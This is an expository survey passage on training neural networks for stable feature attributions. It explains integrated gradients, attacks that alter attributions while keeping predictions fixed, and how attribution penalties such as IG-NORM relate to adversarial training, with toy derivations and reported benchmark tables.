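# Training for stable explanations: its links to adversarial training, its trade-off with accuracy, and its generalisation bounds

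## What stable explanations and adversarial training each ask for

A feature attribution scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to the model's output on a particular input. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the picture. For a model that vets loan applicants, they might be income, savings and age. People use attributions to check models that are too complicated to read directly. Researchers have known since 2017 that a tiny change to the input can rearrange the scores while the prediction stays the same. One defence is to train the model so that its attributions stay stable. This is much like adversarial training, an established technique for keeping predictions stable under small input changes.

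### Saliency maps, integrated gradients and completeness

The saliency map is the simplest attribution for a neural network. It is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input, which gives the slope of the output along each feature. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Simonyan and colleagues, who took the absolute values of the slopes; later work often keeps the signs. The slopes of a linear model are its coefficients, but those of a neural network vary from one input to the next, which causes most of the difficulty in keeping explanations stable.

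A toy model with two features is enough to show this. Let its score be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+2x_1+x_2+10x_1x_2,$$

and let it predict "approve" whenever the score is positive. Its saliency map is $(2+10x_2,\;1+10x_1)$, which at the input $(1,1)$ comes to $(12,11)$. These numbers give the steepness of the score at that point. They do not divide the score of 14 between the two features.

Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, do make such a division. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

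$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the toy model, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the gradient at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line between them is $(2+10\alpha,\;1+10\alpha)$. Its average is $(7,6)$, and since each feature moves by 1, those are also the IG scores. They sum to 13, which equals the rise in the model's score from 1 to 14. IG scores always sum to the change in output. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

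The saliency map lacks this property and can miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is a network component that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$ but is flat at $x=2$, so the saliency map gives the only feature a score of zero there, while IG gives it 1.

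Completeness alone does not determine how to divide the credit between features. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives each feature one half. Both satisfy completeness because their attributions sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide corrected versions with different sets of axioms.

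IG can also use a baseline that isn't neutral. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) computes IG from an input to a slightly perturbed copy of it, so the scores account for the change in output that the perturbation caused.

### The attack on an explanation

An attacker who wants to mislead the reader of an attribution faces a constrained problem. Write $I(x)$ for the attribution at input $x$, $\delta$ for the change to the input, and $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker looks for

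$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to the predicted class at } x+\delta \text{ being the same as at } x .$$

Some studies measure $\delta$ by its largest absolute entry (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) and others by its ordinary length (the $\ell_2$ norm), so their budgets are not directly comparable. Some require only that the predicted class stay the same, while others require every class score to stay nearly constant.

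Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) posed the problem in this form and gave an early demonstration in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a small pre-trained network, and attacked three attributions: the saliency map, IG and the related method DeepLIFT. Their attack took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the dissimilarity between the old and new attributions. Of the images that kept their original label, they used the one whose attribution had changed most. Even when every pixel value moved up or down by 8 at random (on the usual scale of 0 to 255), fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Deliberate attacks with the same limit on pixel changes did far more damage, and IG was the most robust of the three attributions. In one case the network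 still recognised a trailer truck, but the attribution moved to a cloud above it.

Two years later Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that the attacker can choose the new explanation. They altered a photograph of a dog until its attribution matched that of a cat photograph. The attack worked on six attribution methods and changed the network's output by a median of about one part in a thousand.

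Neither result means that the attribution was wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map correctly gives the slope at its input both before and after the attack, and that the fragility is in the network. Stability is separate from faithfulness, which is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relies on. For example, a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

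*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) turns this into an objection. If the model behaves differently on two nearby inputs, the attribution method is not at fault when its attributions differ too, so a fair test of the method should not depend on how robust the model is. The paper proposes taking into account the similarity of the model's outputs as well as that of its inputs. This seems right as a criticism of rankings of attribution methods. It has less force against training for stability, which keeps the method fixed and changes the model, but it is a good reason to treat every stability score as a measure of the model and method together.

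### Why the input Hessian sets the limit

How far can a saliency map move within the budget? Since the map is itself a gradient, its rate of change is a second derivative. The input Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and a first-order expansion gives

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta ,$$

so the map moves by at most about $\|H\|\,\varepsilon$, where $\|H\|$ is the largest factor by which $H$ can stretch a vector. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) has a version without the approximation: if $\|H\|$ stays below $L$ throughout a ball of radius $r$ around the input, no perturbation in that ball moves the map by more than $Lr$. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound by adding up the change along a path from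 the original input to the perturbed one.

In the toy model, the saliency map can change by as much as the bound allows while the score stays the same. At the input $(0,0)$ the score is 1 and the saliency map is $(2,1)$, so the first feature ranks higher. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and 10 in the other two entries, so it stretches vectors by a factor of at most 10. The perturbation $\delta=(0.1,-0.1)$ has length about 0.14. At the new point the score is still $1+0.2-0.1-0.1=1$, but the saliency map is $(1,2)$. The map has moved by about 1.41, the most the bound allows, and the second feature now ranks higher. IG between the two points gives attributions of 0.15 and −0.15, which sum to zero, as completeness requires when the output is unchanged. If the coefficient on $x_1x_2$ were 1 instead of 10, the same perturbation would move the map only to $(1.9,1.1)$.

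Ghorbani and colleagues used the expansion to argue that inputs with many features are especially vulnerable. A linear model's saliency map never changes, so an attack needs some nonlinearity. They considered a single unit, $g(w^\top x)$, with weights $w$ and a curved function $g$. If the attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, each score changes by the fraction $\varepsilon\|w\|_1\,g''/g'$, to first order, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and the vector $w$ has length 1, that sum is 10 for a hundred features and about 388 for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image. This explains why the scores can change more in larger inputs, but not the trailer truck example, because every score in this unit changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. To reorder the features, the Hessian has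 to change the gradient's direction as well as its length, as the interaction term in the toy model does.

The expansion can miss instability in ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and so have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, their saliency maps are piecewise constant and jump at the boundaries between pieces. For example, the function $\max(2x_1+x_2,\;x_1+2x_2)$ has the map $(2,1)$ at the point $(1.001,1)$ and $(1,2)$ at $(1,1.001)$, with the same output at both points. Analyses commonly replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve whose parameter $\beta$ controls the sharpness of its bend. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, a bound that goes to infinity as $\beta$ grows and the curve approaches ReLU. Attackers use the same substitution to find a perturbation, which they then apply to the original network. Mehrpanah,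 Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid this substitution by taking gradients of the log-probability of a class, which has non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network.

How much IG scores change with the input depends on the model's slope as well as its Hessian. In a linear model, each score is the coefficient times the distance from the baseline, so the scores shift with the input even without curvature. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derive a bound for one-layer models, with one term for the curvature and another for the slope.

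### Distance and top-k overlap

"Dist" in the attacker's problem can be defined in two ways. One is the length of the difference between the two score vectors, often after rescaling them so that only their direction counts. The other uses top-k overlap, or P@k, which is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that remain in the top $k$ after the attack. People who read an attribution usually look only at the top few features, which is a reason to use the overlap.

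The choice matters because the two measures can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, illustrate this with a model that has six personal features:

| Attribution | Savings | Income | Education | Spouse | Race | Age | $\ell_2$ distance from original | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | – |
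| After attack A | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 67% |
| After attack B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 100% |

Attack A moves the vector slightly less than attack B, but it replaces income with the applicant's spouse in the top three features. Attack B lowers four scores and leaves the same three features on top. The difference is larger in their image example, where the perturbed map closer to the original keeps 36 per cent of the original's top 50 pixels and the one further away keeps 92 per cent.

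Overlap has weaknesses too. It ignores the order of the top features, so it stays at 100 per cent when attack B puts income above savings. A feature that drops from third place to fourth because its score fell slightly also lowers overlap as much as one whose score collapsed. Because overlap is a count, it changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so methods that target it have to optimise a smooth substitute.

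### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training grew out of attacks on predictions, where a change to an image too small to see makes a classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

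Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the prediction loss, a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed examples.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual approach is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has gone outside. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from many random points and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case for any attack that relies on gradients. Adversarial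 training is slow because the search runs again for every example in every pass over the data.

The inner problem of adversarial training has the same budget as the attack on explanations but a different target. It raises the loss and is most successful when the predicted class flips, whereas an attack on explanations must leave the class unchanged. Take the toy model at $(0,0)$, with each feature free to move by 0.1, and suppose "approve" is the correct answer, so that a lower score means a higher loss. Adversarial training would look for its example on the edge $x_1=-0.1$, where the score reaches its minimum of 0.8. The perturbation that swapped the two features is at the corner $(0.1,-0.1)$, on the opposite edge, where the loss is the same as at $(0,0)$. The model answers "approve" everywhere within this budget, so it would pass a test of its predictions, but its explanation would still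 be open to attack.

An explanation can also be stable when the prediction is not. Without the interaction term, the score is the linear function $1+2x_1+x_2$. Its saliency map is $(2,1)$ at every input, so no attack can change the map. But an attacker with a budget of 0.4 per feature can lower the score at $(0,0)$ from 1 to −0.2, which reverses the decision. So neither kind of robustness implies the other in general, at least when the attribution is the gradient of the score.

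The fragility of explanations and the fragility of predictions could still be linked in real networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by measuring the angle between the direction that most disturbs the saliency map and the direction that most changes the score. They concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal. They studied ordinarily trained networks, so their result leaves open how adversarial training affects the attributions.

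### What a generalisation bound promises

Training lowers a loss on a finite sample, and what matters is the loss on inputs the model has not seen. The average loss on the sample is the empirical risk, the average over the whole population is the true risk, and the difference between them is the generalisation gap. A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how far the true risk can exceed the empirical one. In the version that Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use, for losses between 0 and 1 and a sample of $n$ independent examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-p$ for every model $f$ in the class at once:

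$$R(f)\ \le\ \hat R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/p)}{2n}} .$$

$R$ is the true risk, $\hat R_n$ the empirical risk, and $\mathfrak{R}_S$ the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models, combined with the loss, can fit random labels. With 50,000 examples and $p=0.05$, the last term is about 0.018, so whether the bound is useful depends almost entirely on the complexity. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) verified a closely related bound with a computer proof checker in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. The loss can be any bounded quantity, including the worst loss within a perturbation budget or a measure of how unstable an attribution is.

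A model can have a small generalisation gap and still have a large loss. A classifier that flips a coin has almost no gap, but it is wrong half the time on both the sample and new data. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a model generalises when its empirical risk and its gap are both small. Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that reached about 96 per cent accuracy under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47 per cent on test images. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports around 80 per cent in training and 60 per cent in testing for later methods. The gap fell from 49 points to 20, while test accuracy, which is what a user would notice, rose by 13 points. The distinction matters even more for explanations, because a bound on the gap can guarantee that attributions will be about as stable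 on new inputs as on the training sample, even if they were not stable there at all.

### The questions that follow

The toy model shows that training for stable explanations and adversarial training need not coincide. However, *Robust Attribution Regularization* contains a penalty on attributions that has adversarial training as a special case. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* links its method, which widens the average gap between top and lower features (the ranking thickness), to another min-max problem. Two further questions are whether reducing a model's curvature to stabilise its explanations also makes it less accurate, and what can be proved about stability, both for perturbations of a single input and for inputs the model has never seen.

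## Attribution penalties that contain adversarial training as a special case

In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed robust attribution regularisation, a training objective that can produce either adversarial training or a penalty on unstable attributions, depending on how it measures the size of an attribution. They apply IG to the prediction loss instead of the model's score, so the attributions sum to the change in the loss between a training example $x$ and a neighbouring input $x'$.

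Let $L(x)$ be the loss at $x$, with the label and the parameters held fixed, and let $\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x\to x')$ be the attributions of the loss along the path from $x$ to $x'$. The objective for one example is

$$\rho(x)=L(x)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x\to x')\big).$$

Here $N(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of inputs within the perturbation budget, $s$ is a size function that turns the list of scores into one number, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. IG can also assign attributions to the neurons of an intermediate layer. As the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the values in that layer trace out a path, and IG can be computed along it.

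### What different size functions give

Suppose first that $s$ simply adds up the scores and that $\lambda=1$. By completeness, the scores sum to the change in the loss, so

$$\rho(x)=L(x)+\max_{x'}\big[L(x')-L(x)\big]=\max_{x'}L(x').$$

This is exactly the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues. Because completeness holds for any path and any layer, so does this result. If $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, the objective becomes, by the same algebra, $(1-\lambda)L(x)+\lambda\max_{x'} L(x')$, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial training.

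A crude approximation of IG leads to an older method. In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average of gradients at $m$ points along the path. With $m=1$ only the gradient at $x$ remains, and the score of feature $i$ becomes $(x_i'-x_i)\,\partial L/\partial x_i$. Now let $s$ be the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute scores) raised to a power $q$, and let the budget be $\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$. If $1/p+1/q=1$, Hölder's inequality gives

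$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big\|(x'-x)\odot\nabla L(x)\big\|_1^q=\varepsilon^q\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_q^q ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Setting $\lambda=\lambda'/\varepsilon^q$ leaves the penalty $\lambda'\|\nabla L(x)\|_q^q$, the input-gradient penalty that Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1992. The condition on the norms appears only in the proof, but it matters. The familiar penalty on the squared length of the gradient ($q=2$) corresponds to an $\ell_2$ budget, while an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits each feature separately, calls for the sum of the absolute slopes ($q=1$).

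The attributions can also go to the last layer of all, which is the loss itself. That layer has one value, so it receives the whole change, and with the 1-norm and $\lambda=1$ the objective is

$$L(x)+\max_{x'}\big|L(x')-L(x)\big|\ \ge\ \max_{x'}L(x').$$

This is an upper bound on the adversarial loss. It is exact unless the loss can fall by more than it can rise within the budget.

The 1-norm of the input attributions gives an even larger bound, because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. With $\lambda=1$, a model with a low value of this objective therefore also has a low adversarial loss. The converse can fail, because a low adversarial loss does not rule out large attributions.

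Chen and colleagues also give a version in which the adversary moves the whole data distribution instead of one example at a time. A limit on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions restricts how far the data move on average. The penalty is the largest average attribution the adversary can produce within that limit. With a plain sum and $\lambda=1$, the training objective reduces to one for robust predictions by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. If a term proportional to the distance replaces the hard limit, then under mild conditions the adversary can solve the problem separately for each example. The result closely resembles the per-example objective above, which Chen and colleagues used in their experiments.

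### Why a plain sum is a weak control

The sum recovers adversarial training only because attributions of opposite sign can cancel. Chen and colleagues note that the penalty can therefore be small even when the attributions have changed a great deal.

The toy model $f=1+2x_1+x_2+10x_1x_2$ shows how large the effect can be. Let the input be $(0,0)$, let "approve" be the correct answer, and use the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-f})$, which is 0.313 there. If each feature may move by 0.1, the corners of the budget give these values:

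| Perturbation | Change in loss (sum of the scores) | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | +0.058 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| $(-0.1,+0.1)$ | +0.058 | 0.072 | −0.014 | 0.086 |
| $(+0.1,-0.1)$ | 0 | −0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| $(+0.1,+0.1)$ | −0.093 | −0.058 | −0.035 | 0.093 |

The perturbation $(0.1,-0.1)$ swaps the two features in the saliency map and sums to zero. Its 1-norm is 0.080, larger than the greatest increase in loss within the budget.

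The adversarial loss is $0.313+0.058=0.371$. With the 1-norm, the objective is $0.313+0.093=0.406$, and the maximum comes from a perturbation that makes the model more confident in the right answer. This perturbation does not affect the adversarial loss.

### The equivalence for one-layer models

For one-layer models such as logistic regression, the cancellation does not affect the maximum. Chen and colleagues proved that, for these models, the 1-norm penalty with $\lambda=1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget is identical to adversarial training. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) contains the same result with almost the same proof, and the two papers share three authors.

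The theorem assumes that the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and that the loss has the form $g(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the features. The function $g$ must be non-decreasing, convex and differentiable. Logistic loss meets these conditions.

Write $\Delta=x'-x$ for the perturbation, $z=-y\langle w,x\rangle$ for the starting point and $t=-y\langle w,\Delta\rangle$ for the shift, so that the loss moves from $g(z)$ to $g(z+t)$. The gradient of the loss lies along the line of $w$ at every input, and only its length varies. Averaging it along the path therefore gives

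$$\mathrm{IG}^{L}_i(x\to x')=-y\,w_i\Delta_i\cdot\frac{g(z+t)-g(z)}{t}.$$

The fraction is the slope of the line between two points on the curve $g$, or the derivative $g'(z)$ if $t=0$. Since $g$ never decreases, this slope is never negative, so the 1-norm is the slope times $\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i|$.

It remains to maximise that product. The sum $\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i|$ is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and every corner of the budget reaches that value. Convexity means that the slope grows with $t$, so the slope is greatest where $t$ is greatest, at the corner $\Delta_i=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. There $t=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Both factors reach their maximum at this corner, and the penalty equals $g(z+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)-g(z)$. Adding the clean loss $g(z)$ gives

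$$\rho(x)=g\big(-y\langle w,x\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

This is also the adversarial loss, because a non-decreasing $g$ is largest where $t$ is largest. Chen and colleagues identify it with soft-margin training, a classical method that trains a linear classifier to be correct by some margin. The same argument works for an $\ell_2$ budget, with $\|w\|_2$ in place of $\|w\|_1$.

For example, with logistic loss, $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,0.5)$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weighted sum is $2-0.5=1.5$ and the clean loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1.5})=0.201$. The worst perturbation lowers the first feature and raises the second, giving $x'=(0.9,0.6)$. The weighted sum falls by $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$ to 1.2, and the loss rises by 0.062 to $\ln(1+e^{-1.2})=0.263$. The first feature accounts for two thirds of the drop in the weighted sum and the second for one third, so their attributions are 0.041 and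 0.021. Both are positive, so their 1-norm equals the increase in loss, 0.062.

Other perturbations of the same example show what each assumption does:

- Moving to $(1.1,0.4)$ shifts the weighted sum by 0.3 the other way. The loss falls by only 0.048, because a convex loss is flatter on that side.
- Moving to $(1.1,0.6)$ produces attributions of opposite sign. They sum to −0.018 but have a 1-norm of 0.053. Cancellation therefore does occur in one-layer models, but never at the maximum.
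- The one-term approximation gives a penalty of 0.055, a little below the true 0.062, because it uses the slope at the start of a path along which the loss steepens.

Without convexity the equality can fail. Suppose $g$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which flattens out for badly misclassified examples, and $z=1.5$. Shifting $z$ by 0.3 can raise the loss by 0.041 or lower it by 0.049. The penalty is 0.049, while adversarial training responds only to the rise of 0.041.

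### Where the proof breaks for deeper networks

The first step of the proof fails in a deep network because the gradient changes in both direction and length along the path. As a result, no fixed set of weights determines the sign of each feature's contribution, and the perturbation that raises the loss most need not give every feature a positive attribution.

The toy model has this problem because its features interact. In the table above, the perturbations $(-0.1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.1,+0.1)$ raise the loss by the same amount, but the 1-norm is 0.058 for one and 0.086 for the other. The second use of convexity also fails. Logistic loss is convex in the score, but the score contains the product $x_1x_2$, so the loss is not convex in the features. This is why the loss can fall by 0.093 but rise by only 0.058.

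### Which attribution the theorem stabilises

The equivalence is compatible with the earlier observation that a linear model can have a perfectly stable saliency map and still be open to attacks on its predictions. That observation was about the saliency map of the score, whereas the theorem is about attributions of a change in the loss to the features, and these attributions are large whenever the loss can rise steeply.

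A user would normally compare two attributions that start from the same baseline, one for $x$ and one for $x'$. Chalasani and colleagues begin with the largest 1-norm of the difference between these attributions. They then replace the model's output with the loss, and the difference with the attribution from $x$ to $x'$, because they consider the two intuitively "not too different".

In the logistic example, the change in attributions can be larger than the penalty in the theorem. With baseline $(0,0)$, moving the input from $(1,0.5)$ to $(0.9,0.4)$ changes the attributions of the loss by 0.048 and −0.029. The 1-norm of that change is 0.077, while the penalty never exceeds 0.062. So even for logistic regression, the theorem does not show that adversarial training minimises the change in attributions that a user would see.

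*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) sets up a more general objective that can use the fixed-baseline comparison directly. It penalises the largest dissimilarity between the attributions at $x$ and at a neighbour, for any smooth attribution method and any smooth measure of dissimilarity. If the method is IG with $x$ itself as the baseline, the attribution at $x$ is zero, and the 1-norm distance between the two attributions reduces to the penalty of Chen and colleagues. A second version of the objective also puts the prediction loss inside the maximisation. Setting $\lambda=0$ in that version gives adversarial training, but only because it removes the attribution term. We therefore learn much less about explanations from this case than from the result for the plain sum, which keeps that term.

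In their own methods, Ivankay and colleagues compute both attributions from a black image and penalise $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. Correlation ignores overall scale, so a model cannot reduce this penalty just by making all its attributions smaller. Their AAT method adds the penalty to the clean loss, so it can train for stable attributions without also training for robust predictions, while AdvAAT trains for both.

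### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

Chen and colleagues tested two forms of their objective, both with straight paths and attributions to the input features. IG-NORM uses the 1-norm:

$$L(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x\to x')\big\|_1 .$$

IG-SUM-NORM uses the plain sum plus $\beta$ times the 1-norm. With $\lambda=1$ the clean loss cancels, as it does for the sum alone, and the objective becomes

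$$\max_{x'}\Big\{L(x')+\beta\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x\to x')\big\|_1\Big\}.$$

With $\beta=0$ this is adversarial training, so $\beta$ sets how much the attributions count beyond their effect on the loss.

Training alternates between using PGD to find the neighbour $x'$ with the largest inner term and updating the parameters with that neighbour held fixed. Both steps differentiate an average of gradients, which requires second derivatives. The search takes most of the time, so Chen and colleagues approximated IG with only 5 or 10 points in the search and 50 in the parameter update. On MNIST, 40 search steps with 10 points each require computing 400 gradients per example and differentiating each one again. Ordinary adversarial training with the same number of steps requires 40 gradients.

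The optimisation did not work well. When IG-NORM finished training on MNIST, the prediction loss was typically about 1, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training was unstable for deeper networks, and Chen and colleagues link this to the second derivatives. Their experiments therefore test models for which the penalty was only partly minimised.

### The 2019 experiments

The tests covered four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers (Flower). MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used small networks with two convolutional layers, while GTSRB and Flower used a modest residual network. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and 8 for GTSRB and Flower on a scale from 0 to 255.

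Chen and colleagues used the method of Ghorbani and colleagues to attack the IG attributions of correctly classified test images. They measured top-k overlap with k = 100, or k = 1,000 for Flower. They also reported Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of features and is 1 when the whole ranking is unchanged.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-k overlap | Rank correlation |
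|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 46.61% | 0.176 |
| | Adversarial | 98.40% | 92.47% | 62.56% | 0.242 |
| | IG-NORM | 98.74% | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.284 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34% | 88.17% | 72.45% | 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% | 0.461 |
| | Adversarial | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% | 0.625 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.13% | 65.95% | 59.22% | 0.617 |
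| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% | 0.675 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 98.57% | 21.05% | 54.16% | 0.679 |
| | Adversarial | 97.59% | 83.24% | 68.85% | 0.752 |
| | IG-NORM | 97.02% | 75.24% | 74.81% | 0.756 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68% | 77.12% | 74.04% | 0.768 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.498 |
| | Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.778 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.759 |
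| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.797 |

Adversarial training alone made the attributions more stable on every dataset. On Flower it raised the overlap from 8 to 56 per cent, and IG-SUM-NORM added another 10 points. This fits the theory, in which adversarial training controls the sum of the attributions and the 1-norm also controls the part that cancels out in that sum.

Compared with adversarial training, IG-SUM-NORM raised the overlap by 5 to 26 points. Its accuracy under attack was 3 to 6 points lower on three datasets but 5 points higher on Flower. Flower's test set has only 136 images, so that difference amounts to seven images. IG-NORM had a lower rank correlation than adversarial training on both Fashion-MNIST and Flower, which does not fit Chen and colleagues' summary that their models were consistently better at keeping attributions stable.

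The way Chen and colleagues chose their settings is another reason for caution. They tried several values for the number of points in the parameter update and kept 50, which gave IG-NORM its best attribution stability on MNIST. The table shows that result. With 100 points, which should approximate IG more closely, the overlap was 59.7 per cent, below the 62.6 per cent of adversarial training. They also chose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ by attribution stability.

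The gains also depended partly on the attribution method. When Chen and colleagues attacked and measured saliency maps instead of IG, IG-SUM-NORM still beat adversarial training on three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, it had led by 26 points with IG but trailed by 3 with saliency maps, with an overlap of 55 per cent against 58.

### Sarkar and colleagues' regularisers

The 1-norm weights changes of the same size equally, however important the feature is, and the objective covers only the correct class. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) adds a term to address each of these limitations.

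Their first regulariser uses attributions for two classes, the correct one and the strongest wrong one. It turns each map into a probability distribution over pixels with the softmax function and compares it with the uniform distribution $U$:

$$L_{\mathrm{CACR}}=\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{correct}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Minimising this term spreads the attributions for the wrong class evenly over the image and concentrates those for the correct class on a few pixels.

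The second regulariser, $L_{\mathrm{WACR}}$, penalises each pixel according to whether the change in its attribution has the same sign as the original attribution. If the signs differ, the penalty is the size of the change. If they match, the penalty is the change multiplied by the original attribution, so changes to important pixels are penalised more.

Training minimises the sum of both terms and the prediction loss at a perturbed input. The search for that input maximises $L(x')+\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x\to x')\|_1$, the same objective as in the inner problem of IG-SUM-NORM with $\beta=1$.

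On the same four datasets, Sarkar and colleagues report top-k overlaps of 81.0 per cent for MNIST, 81.5 for Fashion-MNIST, 77.2 for GTSRB and 69.5 for Flower. These overlaps are 3 to 9 points higher than with IG-SUM-NORM, and accuracy is equal or slightly higher both with and without attack. Training took up to 25 per cent longer. On Fashion-MNIST, each regulariser alone gave more than 70 per cent of the improvement in overlap. On MNIST, the first regulariser alone gave about half of the improvement and the second alone gave nearly two thirds.

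They also derive a link to adversarial training by arguing that both regularisers are non-negative, so adding them to the prediction loss gives a surrogate for the adversarial loss. $L_{\mathrm{WACR}}$ is clearly non-negative because it consists of absolute values. For $L_{\mathrm{CACR}}$, they rely on completeness, which means that the attributions for each class sum to its predicted probability, and on the correct class having the higher probability.

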